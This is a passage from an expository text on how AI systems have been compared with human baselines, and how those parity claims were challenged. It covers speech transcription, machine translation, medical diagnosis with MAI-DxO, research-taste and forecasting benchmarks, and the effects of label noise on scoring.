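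ImageNet's 50,000 images are enough to measure a 9% error rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point, so sample size mattered mainly for the human baselines. Wrong labels were a larger problem. They affect 8.6% of the images that show a valid class, so a flawless classifier would have a top-1 error rate of at least 8.6% by the original labels. EVA-02 came close to that minimum, with an error rate of 8.7%, but it still got 8.6% wrong by the corrected labels.

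When an image has several valid labels, a scoring rule that accepts only one can mark a correct answer wrong. Accepting any valid label removes this ambiguity. Some animals may be impossible to identify from a photograph, but a trained person got over 99% of the object images right, so there is little sign of an error floor near the models' results on objects.

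## The human parity claim in speech recognition, 2016–2022

In 2015, IBM's researchers expected machines to transcribe Switchboard calls as accurately as people within a decade. A year later, Microsoft's researchers announced that their system had done it. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reports a word error rate (WER) of 5.8% on the Switchboard half of NIST's 2000 test, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. On the CallHome half, the machine's WER was 11.0% and the transcribers' was 11.3%. IBM published lower human error rates in 2017, and a rescoring by Faria and colleagues in 2022 changed the comparison again.

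### Microsoft's system and its transcribers

Microsoft's researchers trained several neural networks on about 2,000 hours of telephone calls and combined their outputs. Some were convolutional networks, like those that read digits, applied to an image of the sound's frequencies over time. Others were long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process a recording in sequence, in both directions, and carry information from each step to the next. Each network served as an acoustic model, as in IBM's 2015 system.

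For each network, the recogniser used a language model based on word counts to list the 500 most likely transcripts of an utterance. Additional LSTM networks, trained to predict the next word or the previous one, then rescored these lists. Finally, the system lined up the lists from all the networks and chose the word with the most support at each position.

One convolutional network with the word-count model had a WER of 8.6% on Switchboard. Adding the LSTM language models lowered that to 6.6%, and combining networks lowered it to 5.8%. The best component had a WER of 6.4% on Switchboard and 12.2% on CallHome, so without the combination the system would have made more errors than the transcribers on both.

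For the human baseline, Microsoft used a transcription company that already handled dozens of hours of its speech each week. One week, the researchers added the NIST recordings to the batch without comment. As usual, one person transcribed each recording from scratch and a second listened and corrected errors. The transcribers heard the same short clips that the machine was given, with only one side of the call. This separated the speakers, which made transcription easier, but it also removed the rest of the conversation. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) add in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that Microsoft adjusted the format of the human transcripts by trial and error to suit NIST's scoring, which they call "cheating" in the people's favour.

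The Switchboard half has about 21,400 words, so the machine's lead of 0.1 percentage points is about 21 words. Stolcke and Droppo found no significant difference between the machine and the transcribers on any of three standard tests. A tie is enough for parity, but only with the transcription company's ordinary work. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues made that clearer in the journal version, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, where they changed "Achieving" in the original title to "Toward" and described the human figure as an error rate for "commercial bulk transcription".

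### IBM's three transcribers

Microsoft's 5.9% looked high to IBM's researchers, who knew that Lippmann had quoted 4%. Saon, Kurata and colleagues had the Australian company Appen transcribe the same calls again for *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Three native speakers of American English, chosen for the quality of their past work, each transcribed all the calls, and a fourth, more senior transcriber checked the results. The first pass took 12 to 14 times the length of the recording, and the check took up to twice its length.

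| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| Transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| Transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's machine, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's machine, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues took transcriber 2's checked work as the human standard and concluded that machines had not reached parity. On Switchboard, that conclusion depends on which transcriber is the standard. IBM's own machine made slightly fewer errors than transcriber 1 and slightly more than the other two. Choosing the best of three transcribers by their test scores also slightly overstates human accuracy, because the top score is partly luck. On CallHome, the choice hardly matters, because even the least accurate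 transcriber's unchecked work had clearly fewer errors than either machine's.

IBM also objected to the Switchboard result because 36 of the 40 speakers in the test calls also appear in the training calls, some in as many as eight conversations. A network may do well on their speech because it has already learned how they talk. Saon and colleagues thought the average error rate over six sets of test recordings, about 8% for their system, was more realistic.

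Stolcke and Droppo tested this objection by separating out the four speakers whose speech was not in the machine's training data. The machine's error rate was 7.5% for them and 5.9% for the others. But the transcribers, who had not trained on anybody's speech, had error rates of 7.7% and 6.0%, so the four were probably harder to understand. This is some evidence against a large advantage from training on the same speakers, but error rates vary so much from speaker to speaker that a comparison based on four people could easily miss an advantage of a percentage point, which would be enough to change the result on Switchboard.

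### Why the human error rate on CallHome fell from 11.3% to 6.8%

Most of the difference seems to come from words that Microsoft's transcribers left out. Their errors on CallHome consisted of:

- omitted words, 6.5%
- wrong words, 4.1%
- added words, 0.7%.

Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times, "and" 59 times and "it" 48 times. IBM's best transcriber left out the same words 20, 18 and 15 times. The ten words each omitted most often account for 444 omissions by Microsoft's transcribers and 135 by IBM's. If all omissions fell in that proportion, IBM's transcriber would have left out about 2% of the words, compared with 6.5% for Microsoft's, which would account for the whole difference of 4.5 percentage points.

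Working conditions probably explain why. IBM's researchers told Stolcke and Droppo that their transcribers could hear entire conversations. That context helps more when the speakers are friends or relatives, who mention people and events the transcriber doesn't know, than when they are strangers discussing a set topic. The IBM transcribers also knew the purpose of the work, had studied the conventions behind the answer key, and listened to everything several times. Microsoft's transcribers had to produce a lot of text, and they could save time by leaving out a mumbled "I".

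Microsoft used short clips because its recogniser also treated each utterance separately. The comparison was fair in that people and machine had the same input. But, as Stolcke and Droppo acknowledge, the short clips removed the context of surrounding utterances, which people can use and the recogniser of the time could not.

### How much effort a human baseline should include

Glenn, Strassel and colleagues had already measured the effect of effort in *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency* (2010), which compared careful and quick transcription at the Linguistic Data Consortium, the distributor of Switchboard. On calls from NIST's 2003 test, careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of the words, and quick transcribers on 9.6%. Zayats, Tran and colleagues report in *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* that 95% of the careful transcribers' disagreements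 were "judgment calls" about contractions, stumbles, and fast or unclear speech.

These are rates of disagreement, which are higher than each person's error rate. Suppose one transcriber gets a share a of the words wrong and another gets a share b wrong. If they rarely slip on the same word, they will disagree on about

a + b

of the words. Two people with error rates of 2.2% would therefore disagree on about 4.4%. The same applies whenever somebody scores a person against a reference that another person wrote. The measured error rate includes the mistakes in the reference, so IBM's best transcriber may have misheard far fewer than 5.1% of the words.

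More effort can push the figure lower. In 1998, ISIP's staff re-transcribed Switchboard and had every transcriber check the same conversation, then settled their differences to produce a common reference. ISIP's *CROSS-VALIDATION*, a slide about that project, puts the remaining error rate at about 2%, mostly on contractions and on words spoken while laughing. Zayats and colleagues compared 1.3 million words of these new transcripts with older ones and found that they differed on 5% of the words. The earlier transcribers had missed words four times as often as they had added words nobody said.

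Human error rates on telephone conversation therefore run from about 2% to over 11%, though not all on the same calls. Stolcke and Droppo asked how much effort the human benchmark should allow, since one could always hire more transcribers or let them discuss difficult passages. The answer depends on the purpose of the comparison. A business that wants to replace a transcription service should compare the machine with that service, while someone who wants to know how much information the recordings contain should use the best human transcript available, however long it took to make.

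Microsoft's system had a WER of 5.8% on Switchboard, even though much of its training material came from quick transcription, which had a 9.6% disagreement rate. Unlike mistakes in a test's answer key, mistakes in training transcripts do not set a minimum error rate. If a transcriber once mishears "in" as "and", many correct examples elsewhere can outweigh the mistake.

### Different errors behind the same average

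The machine and Microsoft's transcribers tended to have trouble with the same speakers. Across the 40 speakers in each half of the test, Stolcke and Droppo found that the two error rates had a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. The machine and the transcribers both mostly confused or dropped short words such as "a", "the", "and" and "I". The one obvious difference was that the machine often wrote "uh-huh" for a hesitation such as "uh". People seldom mix these up, since "uh-huh" means that the other person should carry on and "uh" means that the speaker has not finished. But these mistakes accounted for only about 0.2 percentage points of the machine's WER.

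The pair also ran an informal test at a conference in New Orleans in 2017. Visitors, most of them with some experience in speech processing, saw the reference transcript for one utterance next to a human and a machine transcript, and tried to pick out the human one. They were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which does not differ significantly from guessing. Because of a technical problem, they could not listen to the recordings. They also judged one utterance at a time, so they could not have noticed a pattern that only shows up over hundreds of utterances, such as leaving out more words.

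In 2021, Mansfield, Ng and colleagues re-examined the same transcripts in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* and found that people tended to miss words, while the machine tended to get them wrong. On CallHome, the machine omitted 49% fewer words than the transcribers, but it was 80% more likely to misrecognise a content word (roughly, a noun, main verb or adjective) and three times as likely to insert one that nobody had said.

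Mansfield and colleagues doubted that the shared list of common errors meant much, since people say words like "I" and "the" so often that they will be near the top of any such list. They therefore divided the errors on each kind of word by how often it occurred. Conversational words, such as "uh-huh", "um" and "well", had the highest error rate, with the transcribers missing 8% of them on Switchboard and over 13% on CallHome.

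WER counts a missing "um", which is usually harmless, the same as a wrong noun, which can change the meaning, so it may have made the machine look better than it was. As a rough check, we can count only the wrong and added words in Microsoft's figures. The transcribers then had lower error rates than the machine on both CallHome (4.8% against 7.9%) and Switchboard (3.3% against 4.0%). Mansfield and colleagues also found that wrong words tended to be more predictable than the right ones, and that this tendency was stronger for the machine than for people. A reader is less likely to notice a mistake that fits the sentence.

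Transcribers may leave out "uh-huh" and "um", but listeners use them to judge when to speak, so the omissions do matter for a machine that has to hold a conversation. Mansfield and colleagues concluded that such a machine may need a lower WER than human transcribers to converse as well as people do.

Later researchers could not reproduce the earlier study's exact error rates because it had not described its transcript clean-up in enough detail. With their own clean-up, which treated a contraction as one word, the error rates were 6.9% for the machine and 7.0% for people on Switchboard, and 12.9% and 14.0% on CallHome. The clean-up choices changed the results by more than the 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points that had separated the machine and people in 2016.

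### IBM's results in 2021

Machine error rates continued to fall. Microsoft reached 5.1% on Switchboard in 2017, according to Beaver, who reviewed the parity claims for *AI Magazine* in 2022. Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury then reached 4.3% at IBM by combining four networks that turn sound directly into text (*On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, 2021). With only 300 hours of training speech, one combination had a word error rate of 5.0%, better than the 5.5% of IBM's 2017 system, which had used nearly 2,000 hours.

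They compared their best system with IBM's human measurements on five sets of calls:

| Calls | Machine | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Switchboard, 2000 test | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| CallHome, 2000 test | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 2002 test | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 2003 test, two parts | 7.2% and 5.9% | 4.5% for the whole |
| 2004 test | 5.2% | 4.7% |

CallHome was the stronger result. In 2017 the best human transcriber made a third fewer errors on those calls than IBM's system, and four years later the two were level. But the system matched or beat people only on the test from 2000, which IBM had also used to tune its recogniser. It was slightly behind people on the 2002 and 2004 tests and clearly behind on the 2003 test. Tüske and colleagues gave three possible reasons for their good result on Switchboard: the tuning, the presence of some test speakers in the training calls, and that IBM may have overestimated human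 error.

Parity on these calls also did not mean parity on other speech. Beaver cites comparisons in which commercial recognisers got 14% to 18% of the words wrong in podcasts in 2020, and 10% to 14% in YouTube clips in June 2022. He notes that Microsoft's group had acknowledged that matching people on one test is different from matching them everywhere. *The timing bottleneck* (2023) tested recognisers on natural conversation in six languages, and none came near the 5% error rate that researchers often quote for people. The recognisers lost up to 15% of the speech because they could not represent two people talking at once. Switchboard avoids this problem by recording each speaker separately.

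### Correcting the Switchboard answer key

IBM gave the output of its 2021 system to Faria and colleagues at Mod9, a company that sells speech recognition. They hired a linguist to correct the answer key by listening closely to every call. The linguist could look at transcripts from four human services but not at any machine's, so if this influenced the new key at all, it should have favoured people. The table shows how IBM's WER changed as Faria and colleagues added one correction after another:

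| Scoring | WER of IBM's system |
|---|---:|
| Original key and original list of equivalent spellings | 4.63% |
| NIST's later lists of equivalent spellings | 4.39% |
| Corrected key | 2.72% |
| Short and full forms, such as "I'm" and "I am", both accepted | 2.63% |
| Hesitations left out of the machine's transcript | 2.45% |
| "Uh-huh" and similar words made optional, then left out | 2.37% |
| Each side of a call scored as one piece | 2.30% |

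The corrected key accounts for 1.67 of the 2.33 percentage points, or a little over 70%. The old key expands contractions, such as "I'm" to "I am", which can inflate the error rate. If a system transcribes "I'm" as "him", it has made one mistake, but the scorer counts two, a wrong word and a missing one.

Without the 0.26 points gained by leaving out hesitations, "uh-huh" and similar words, the machine's WER would still have been only about 2.6%.

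Faria and colleagues also bought transcripts of the same calls from human transcription services and scored them by the new key and rules. Besides WER, they calculated precision, which ignores omissions and measures only the share of words in a transcript that are correct.

| Transcript | WER | Precision | Price per minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TranscribeMe, "verbatim" quality | 4.33% | 97.5% | $2.75 |
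| Rev | 4.84% | 97.3% | $1.25 |
| cielo24 | 11.72% | 97.2% | $2.00 |
| TranscribeMe, "first draft" quality | 12.95% | 97.3% | $0.79 |
| Microsoft's commercial recogniser | 4.50% | 96.4% | $0.03 |
| IBM's research system | 2.30% | 98.1% | not on sale |

The two less accurate services had nearly the same precision as the others but left out more words, capturing only 88% or 89% of what people said, compared with about 96% for the two better services. Some of these errors may come from the scoring. Neither transcript marked who was speaking, so Faria and colleagues had to merge both sides of each call into one reference, which may be wrong where people talked over each other.

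Microsoft's commercial recogniser had a lower WER than three of the four services at a small fraction of the price, but every service had higher precision. Only IBM's research system beat all four services on both measures. It had an advantage because it received calls already cut into utterances, while the services got whole calls. Pre-cut calls lowered the WER of five other recognisers by between almost nothing and 1.3 percentage points. Adding 1.3 points to the IBM system's WER would bring it to 3.6%, still lower than the best service's.

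### The parity verdict after the corrections

Faria and colleagues called the 2.3% super-human. That is a fair description compared with paid transcription services, although the machine still had the advantage of tuning and familiar speakers. It is much less certain that the machine outperforms careful transcribers. IBM's best human figure of 5.1% was scored against the old reference transcript, so comparing it with 2.3% would repeat the mistake of comparing error rates from different references.

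The corrected key alone lowered the WERs of six recognisers by 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points. If it did the same for IBM's best transcriber, that person's WER would fall from 5.1% to between 2.7% and 3.4%, and the other rule changes might take off a few tenths more. The result would be close to the machine's 2.3%, and a transcriber who could consult colleagues might do better. On this evidence, machines were transcribing Switchboard calls more accurately than ordinary commercial transcribers by 2022, but the gap between machines and careful people was too small to tell which was more accurate.

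By this estimate, mistakes and arbitrary choices in the reference transcripts accounted for perhaps two percentage points of the 5.9% human error rate, so Microsoft's baseline understated human accuracy. But the same flaws inflated the machine's error rate too, and correcting them would probably have left the two about level, as Microsoft claimed.

### How much of the remaining error was a floor

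The title of IBM's 2021 paper referred to a limit, and progress on Switchboard had indeed slowed. The lowest WER fell by 36% between 2015 and 2017, from 8.0% to 5.1%, but by only 16% over the next four years. Label noise exaggerates the slowdown because it adds a roughly constant amount to every result. If the old key and rules added 2.0 points each time, which is the difference between IBM's published 4.3% and the corrected 2.3%, the underlying error rate would have fallen from 6.0% to 3.1% and then to 2.3%. The second drop would be 26% instead of 16%, so progress still slowed, but by less than the published results suggest.

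Later work suggests that the problem is general. McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, had people transcribe the same speech in deliberately different styles, and concluded that published WERs probably overstate the errors that affect content considerably. According to *asr_eval* (2026), about 1% to 2% of words have more than one acceptable spelling or form, even in clear recordings. If half of a recogniser's 3% WER comes from a reference transcript that accepts only one form, its WER would be 1.5% with every acceptable form counted as correct.

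A recogniser can also score too well by learning to repeat the kinds of mistakes found in the reference transcripts. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) proposes a test for this. A panel of independent recognisers finds places where the recording seems to contradict the reference, and the researchers count how often another model repeats the reference's mistake. In VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, the panel agreed on 1,113 such mistakes in 745 clips. Nobody seems to have run this test on IBM's 2021 system, but correcting the Switchboard references helped it slightly less than it helped the other five recognisers. We would expect this if it had learned some of the old references' mistakes, though the differences are small and could have other causes. It cannot have learned most of them, because the correction removed over a third of its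 errors.

After all the corrections, IBM's system still got about 490 words wrong in two hours of calls. Some of those words may be impossible for anyone to identify. Stolcke and Droppo point out that people swallow parts of words in conversation and rely on knowledge that an outsider lacks. They also warn that transcribers can agree more often by adopting a rule for doubtful cases, without understanding the speech any better.

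Recognisers' lists of alternative transcripts give limited evidence about the error floor. For one of Microsoft's networks in 2016, the best of the 500 candidates for each utterance had a WER of 2.7% on Switchboard, less than half that of the full system. Faria and colleagues used the answer key to choose the best version of every phrase from a standard recogniser of their own, which cut its WER from about 6% to 0.18%. The right words were therefore almost always among the candidates, and choosing better among them could have removed most of the errors if the recording contained enough information to identify the right ones. It may not, and some phrases had thousands of candidates, so the 0.18% is not an estimate of the error floor on Switchboard. The 2.3% is a better guide because a machine achieved it without the answer key, so the floor for these 40 speakers is no higher than about 2.3%.

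## Later parity claims and the rules for measuring humans, 2018–2026

In March 2018, while its speech result was still disputed, Microsoft claimed parity again, for translating news from Chinese into English. A sentence can have many good translations, so Microsoft couldn't just count the machine's errors against a reference and had to ask people to judge the translations. The result depended on whose translations the machine was compared with and who did the judging.

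### Microsoft's translation claim

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine and human translations. They used articles from the 2017 test of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation of it, then used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Three workers scored each sentence. The researchers included deliberately damaged translations to catch careless workers, and adjusted the scores because some workers marked more harshly than others.

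| Translation | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Microsoft's best-scoring research system | 69.0 |
| Professional translators working from scratch | 68.5 |
| People correcting the output of Google Translate | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system in the 2017 test | 62.3 |
| WMT's own human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translator | 56.0 |
| Google's public translator | 54.1 |

The research system tied with the professionals and scored seven points higher than WMT's human translation, which Hassan and colleagues knew contained errors. If Microsoft had used that translation as the human baseline, it could have claimed that its system was well above human level.

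Under this definition, parity is also easier to reach in a small test. The crowd workers scored the same sentences in three rounds, with about 600 scores per translation in each. In two rounds, the corrected Google output was not significantly different from the professional translation, so it also counted as reaching parity. When the researchers pooled all three rounds, it was significantly worse.

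### Whole articles, professional raters and original texts

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk suspected that raters could not see the machine's mistakes in isolated sentences. They asked eight professional translators to compare the same machine and professional translations, with ties allowed. Four saw the Chinese original as well and judged which translation expressed its meaning better. The other four saw only the English and judged which was better English. Both groups rated single sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

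| Judgement | Preferred the human version | Preferred the machine | Human share, without ties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 | 46% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 | 58% |
| English, single sentences | 106 | 66 | 62% |
| English, whole articles | 99 | 44 | 69% |

The raters again found no significant difference between the human and machine translations when they judged the meaning of single sentences, which is what Microsoft had tested. For whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. In one article about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine used three different names, including "Twitter Move Car", each of which might pass in a sentence on its own.

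Microsoft's result also depended on asking raters only about meaning. Raters who judged only the English preferred the human version even in single sentences. Läubli and colleagues had expected fluency to be the machine's strength. They suggest that native Chinese speakers, who made up much of the group that saw the Chinese text, may have been more tolerant of the machine's literal translations.

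The study was small, and the raters often disagreed with each other. If every judgement were independent, the rise from 46% to 58% would be about two and a half standard errors. But the sentence results come from only half the raters, because the others had already seen some of the sentences in the articles, so two raters with unusual tastes could have shifted the result. The evidence that professionals preferred the human articles is stronger than the evidence for how much context changed their preferences.

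Toral and colleagues, in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), pointed out that some of the Chinese articles in the WMT test had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the wording of the original, which makes it easier for a machine to translate back. When they considered only articles originally written in Chinese, they found that the machine had not reached parity. Läubli and colleagues had avoided the problem by using only such articles. Toral and colleagues also found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human and machine translations apart.

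The two groups later wrote *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) together. It advises researchers to use professional translators as raters, show them whole documents, ask about fluency as well as meaning, start from texts in their original language, and avoid heavily editing the human translations for style. Such editing can make a translation read better but stray from the source.

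In 2019, WMT's organisers reported human parity or better for three language pairs. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) repeated the comparison with more context and more proficient raters, and rejected all the claims except parity from English to German. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators with access to the whole document marked individual errors in the best systems' output from WMT's 2020 test. They clearly preferred the human translations, and ranked the systems quite differently than WMT's crowd workers did.

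By 2025, WMT had adopted much of this advice. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task: Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets* (2025) describes tests with professional annotators and whole documents. The organisers chose difficult texts because they worried that easy ones no longer separated the best systems. A small or easy test can likewise fail to separate systems from people, producing a tie.

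### What reports on human baselines leave out

Language models had passed the human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two sets of reading and reasoning tests. Tedeschi and colleagues argued in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) that these scores did not support claims of superhuman understanding. People and models had often answered different sets of questions, some answer keys contained errors, and the reports frequently omitted who the people were or what they were paid.

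In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that researchers neither measured nor documented human performance well enough to support firm comparisons with AI. They also provided a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines.

In a more recent audit, Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports on tests that ask models questions about pictures. Only 49 included a human baseline, and of those, one stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Yet viewing conditions greatly affected human accuracy in the Kang team's own experiments.

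Anyone planning a human baseline, or reading about one, can use the following list, which combines points from this literature and from the translation dispute:

- Sampling: decide which population the people should represent, then report how many took part, their qualifications and how the researchers found them. Give people and machines the same items, or a random sample of the same items.
- Incentives: pay people enough to take care, and reward accuracy rather than speed. Plant a few items with obvious answers to detect those who are guessing.
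- Tools: state whether people could use reference works, the internet, colleagues or AI. If the aim is to compare a machine with normal professional work, they should have what professionals normally use.
- Time: report any limit and how long people actually took. A tired person on the fortieth item may do worse than on the first.
- Matched conditions: give both sides the same information, instructions, scoring and number of attempts, and explain any differences that remain.
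- Uncertainty: give a range that allows for having tested only some people on only some items. Before claiming parity, decide how large a difference would matter, and check that the range excludes a difference that large.

Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should also justify their choice of human score if it is neither an average nor the same measure they use for the model. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

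### Doctors against MAI-DxO

Microsoft compared its medical system MAI-DxO with doctors, and later repeated the comparison under different rules. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The doctor or machine starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers each request, and makes up plausible results for tests the real doctors never ordered. Another model marks the diagnosis as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

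In the 2025 study, 21 doctors from the US and UK got 19.9% of their diagnoses right. One version of MAI-DxO got 79.9% right, and another, which combined several runs, reached 85.5%. Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from using search engines, language models or any other online medical information, to keep them from finding the published cases, but acknowledged that doctors normally have such help.

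Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had denied doctors textbooks, colleagues and other core resources of modern medicine, and that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions. In October 2026, *Science* published a new version of the study that included doctors who could use textbooks and web searches. The 2026 results below come from the Korean news report *"Better than a Doctor"* (Park, 2026).

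| Comparison | Doctors' accuracy | MAI-DxO's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2025, difficult cases, doctors without references | 19.9% | 79.9% |
| 2026, difficult cases, doctors without references | 22% | 83% |
| 2026, difficult cases, doctors with references | 36% | 83% |
| 2026, US emergency department cases | 47% | 80% |

The ban on references explains only a small part of the gap between the doctors and the machine. The critics were right that references matter, since using them cut the doctors' error rate from 78% to 64% and reduced the machine's advantage from 3.8 times as many correct diagnoses to 2.3 times. But the machine's error rate was 17%, so doctors with references still made nearly four times as many errors.

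Sampling is a more serious problem. Seventeen of the 21 doctors in the 2025 study were in primary care, and the other four were hospital generalists. The journal picks difficult, instructive cases, and a generalist would often refer such patients to a specialist. IT Home (2026), in a Chinese report on the *Science* study, notes that the new comparison also left out specialists. A fair description of the 2025 result is that MAI-DxO is much better than an unaided generalist at solving cases that generalists are not expected to handle alone.

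Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether an AI system that combines many specialties should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. The answer depends on where people would use it. A lone generalist may be the realistic alternative in a remote clinic with no specialists nearby, but in a large hospital the alternative is the team. Nobody has measured how well a team would do on this test. It might do very well, because hospital doctors eventually established a final diagnosis for every case in the collection.

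The 2025 comparison was also unequal in other ways. The doctors saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the headline figures for the machine cover all 304. This probably didn't help the machine, because AI systems generally did better on the 56. The doctors had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. That is a short time for a case that fills several journal pages, and the doctors might have done better with fewer cases and a reward for accuracy.

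In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as keeping a list of possible diagnoses or arguing against the favourite. Using a panel probably doesn't explain why it beat individual human doctors, because OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% right without the panel. The panel mostly made diagnosis cheaper by ordering fewer expensive tests.

The main conclusion also holds despite the small number of doctors, because the machine's lead of 60 percentage points is much larger than the margin of error. The doctors made 764 diagnoses, which would give a margin of about 3 points if each were independent. At worst, if all the doctors were right or wrong together on each case, the 56 cases would give a margin of about 10 points. The best doctor got 41% right without references, which was more than the average doctor with references in 2026 but still far below the machine.

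In 2025 it was much less clear whether the lead extended to ordinary medicine. The journal's cases included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. The emergency cases in the 2026 study are closer to everyday practice, and on those the doctors made about 2.7 times as many errors as MAI-DxO, a smaller ratio than on the difficult cases. Microsoft has since begun a study at a Boston hospital that will test the system with real patients instead of a language model standing in for them.

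### The best expert, a team or a typical person

Some studies in 2026 chose a harder human standard. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the human baseline for that task.

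People and models worked under closely matched conditions. Both described the experiments they wanted, and the same AI agent wrote the code and ran them, so a slow programmer was at no disadvantage. Both had up to 40 hours on one processor and 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, so the baseline does not measure what a researcher working with AI could do.

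The score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, so it beat the expert baseline, but perhaps only slightly. Another model, Fable 5.1, scored 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse. Its range of 0.76 to 3.81 includes 1, so it may be better or worse than the experts.

Using the best human attempt as the baseline raises it considerably. Suppose three equally good experts try a task, and luck typically changes the computing time they need by a factor of two in either direction. The best of the three will be about 1.8 times as efficient as a typical attempt, and the best of two about 1.5 times. The baseline therefore gets harder to beat as researchers recruit more people, even if the people are no better. Each model's score was an average over six runs, so comparing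 it with the best human attempt put the models at a disadvantage, and Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert is probably more than 2.3 times. But the 95% range comes from resampling the tasks and the runs, so it doesn't fully allow for the luck of which experts took part.

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), discussion raised the rate of agreement among people. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Their estimated rate of agreement was 77% on the final 92 pairs, which were chosen partly because the researchers felt strongly about them. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60%. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the models could not discuss anything, and that people had agreed no more often than chance before their discussions. The reply confirmed both points but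 argued that giving models extra thinking time was more principled than giving them a discussion. With 92 pairs, the model's 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the model may have been close to guessing.

Forecasting has had a similar dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that it compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd. In July 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

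The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of bots. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions in its tournament, and Metaculus compared them with the top ten of 173 bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that in the following round the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. The complaint about ForecastBench doesn't apply here because the teams are the same size, but selecting the top bots from so many entrants may overstate their skill if it rewards good luck on the same questions.

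The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison, as it did for transcription. Lawmakers face the same choice with automated vehicles, which they can compare with the average driver or with a careful and competent one.

### Andrew Ng's objection

The computer scientist Andrew Ng argues that beating people on a test can be a poor goal even when the people are well chosen. In his 2021 course *Introduction to Machine Learning in Production*, he gives the example of transcribers who hear "um" at the start of a request. Suppose 70% of them put a comma after it and 30% put three dots. Both are fine, but the test accepts only what one randomly chosen transcriber wrote. Another transcriber will match it with probability

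0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

A machine that always uses the comma matches the reference transcript 70% of the time. Its measured error rate is 30%, compared with 42% for people, although it recognizes speech no better than they do.

This can also hide real mistakes. If one request in ten begins with "um", the comma gives the machine a 1.2-percentage-point advantage across all requests. It could misunderstand an extra 1% of requests and still appear better than people. The contractions in the old Switchboard transcripts show that such arbitrary choices can affect real tests too.

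Ng recommends agreeing on a convention and correcting the labels. That raises the human score and makes it harder to claim that a machine is superior, but it also gives the machine better training examples. He still considers human performance useful for estimating what accuracy is possible, but objects to treating it as proof that a system is good enough to use. MAI-DxO, for example, got one in five of the emergency cases wrong. To decide whether that is acceptable, a hospital would need to know which illnesses the system missed and whether anyone would catch the mistakes in time, which it cannot learn from the doctors' 53% error rate.

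## Scaling curves with a constant term, 2017–2026

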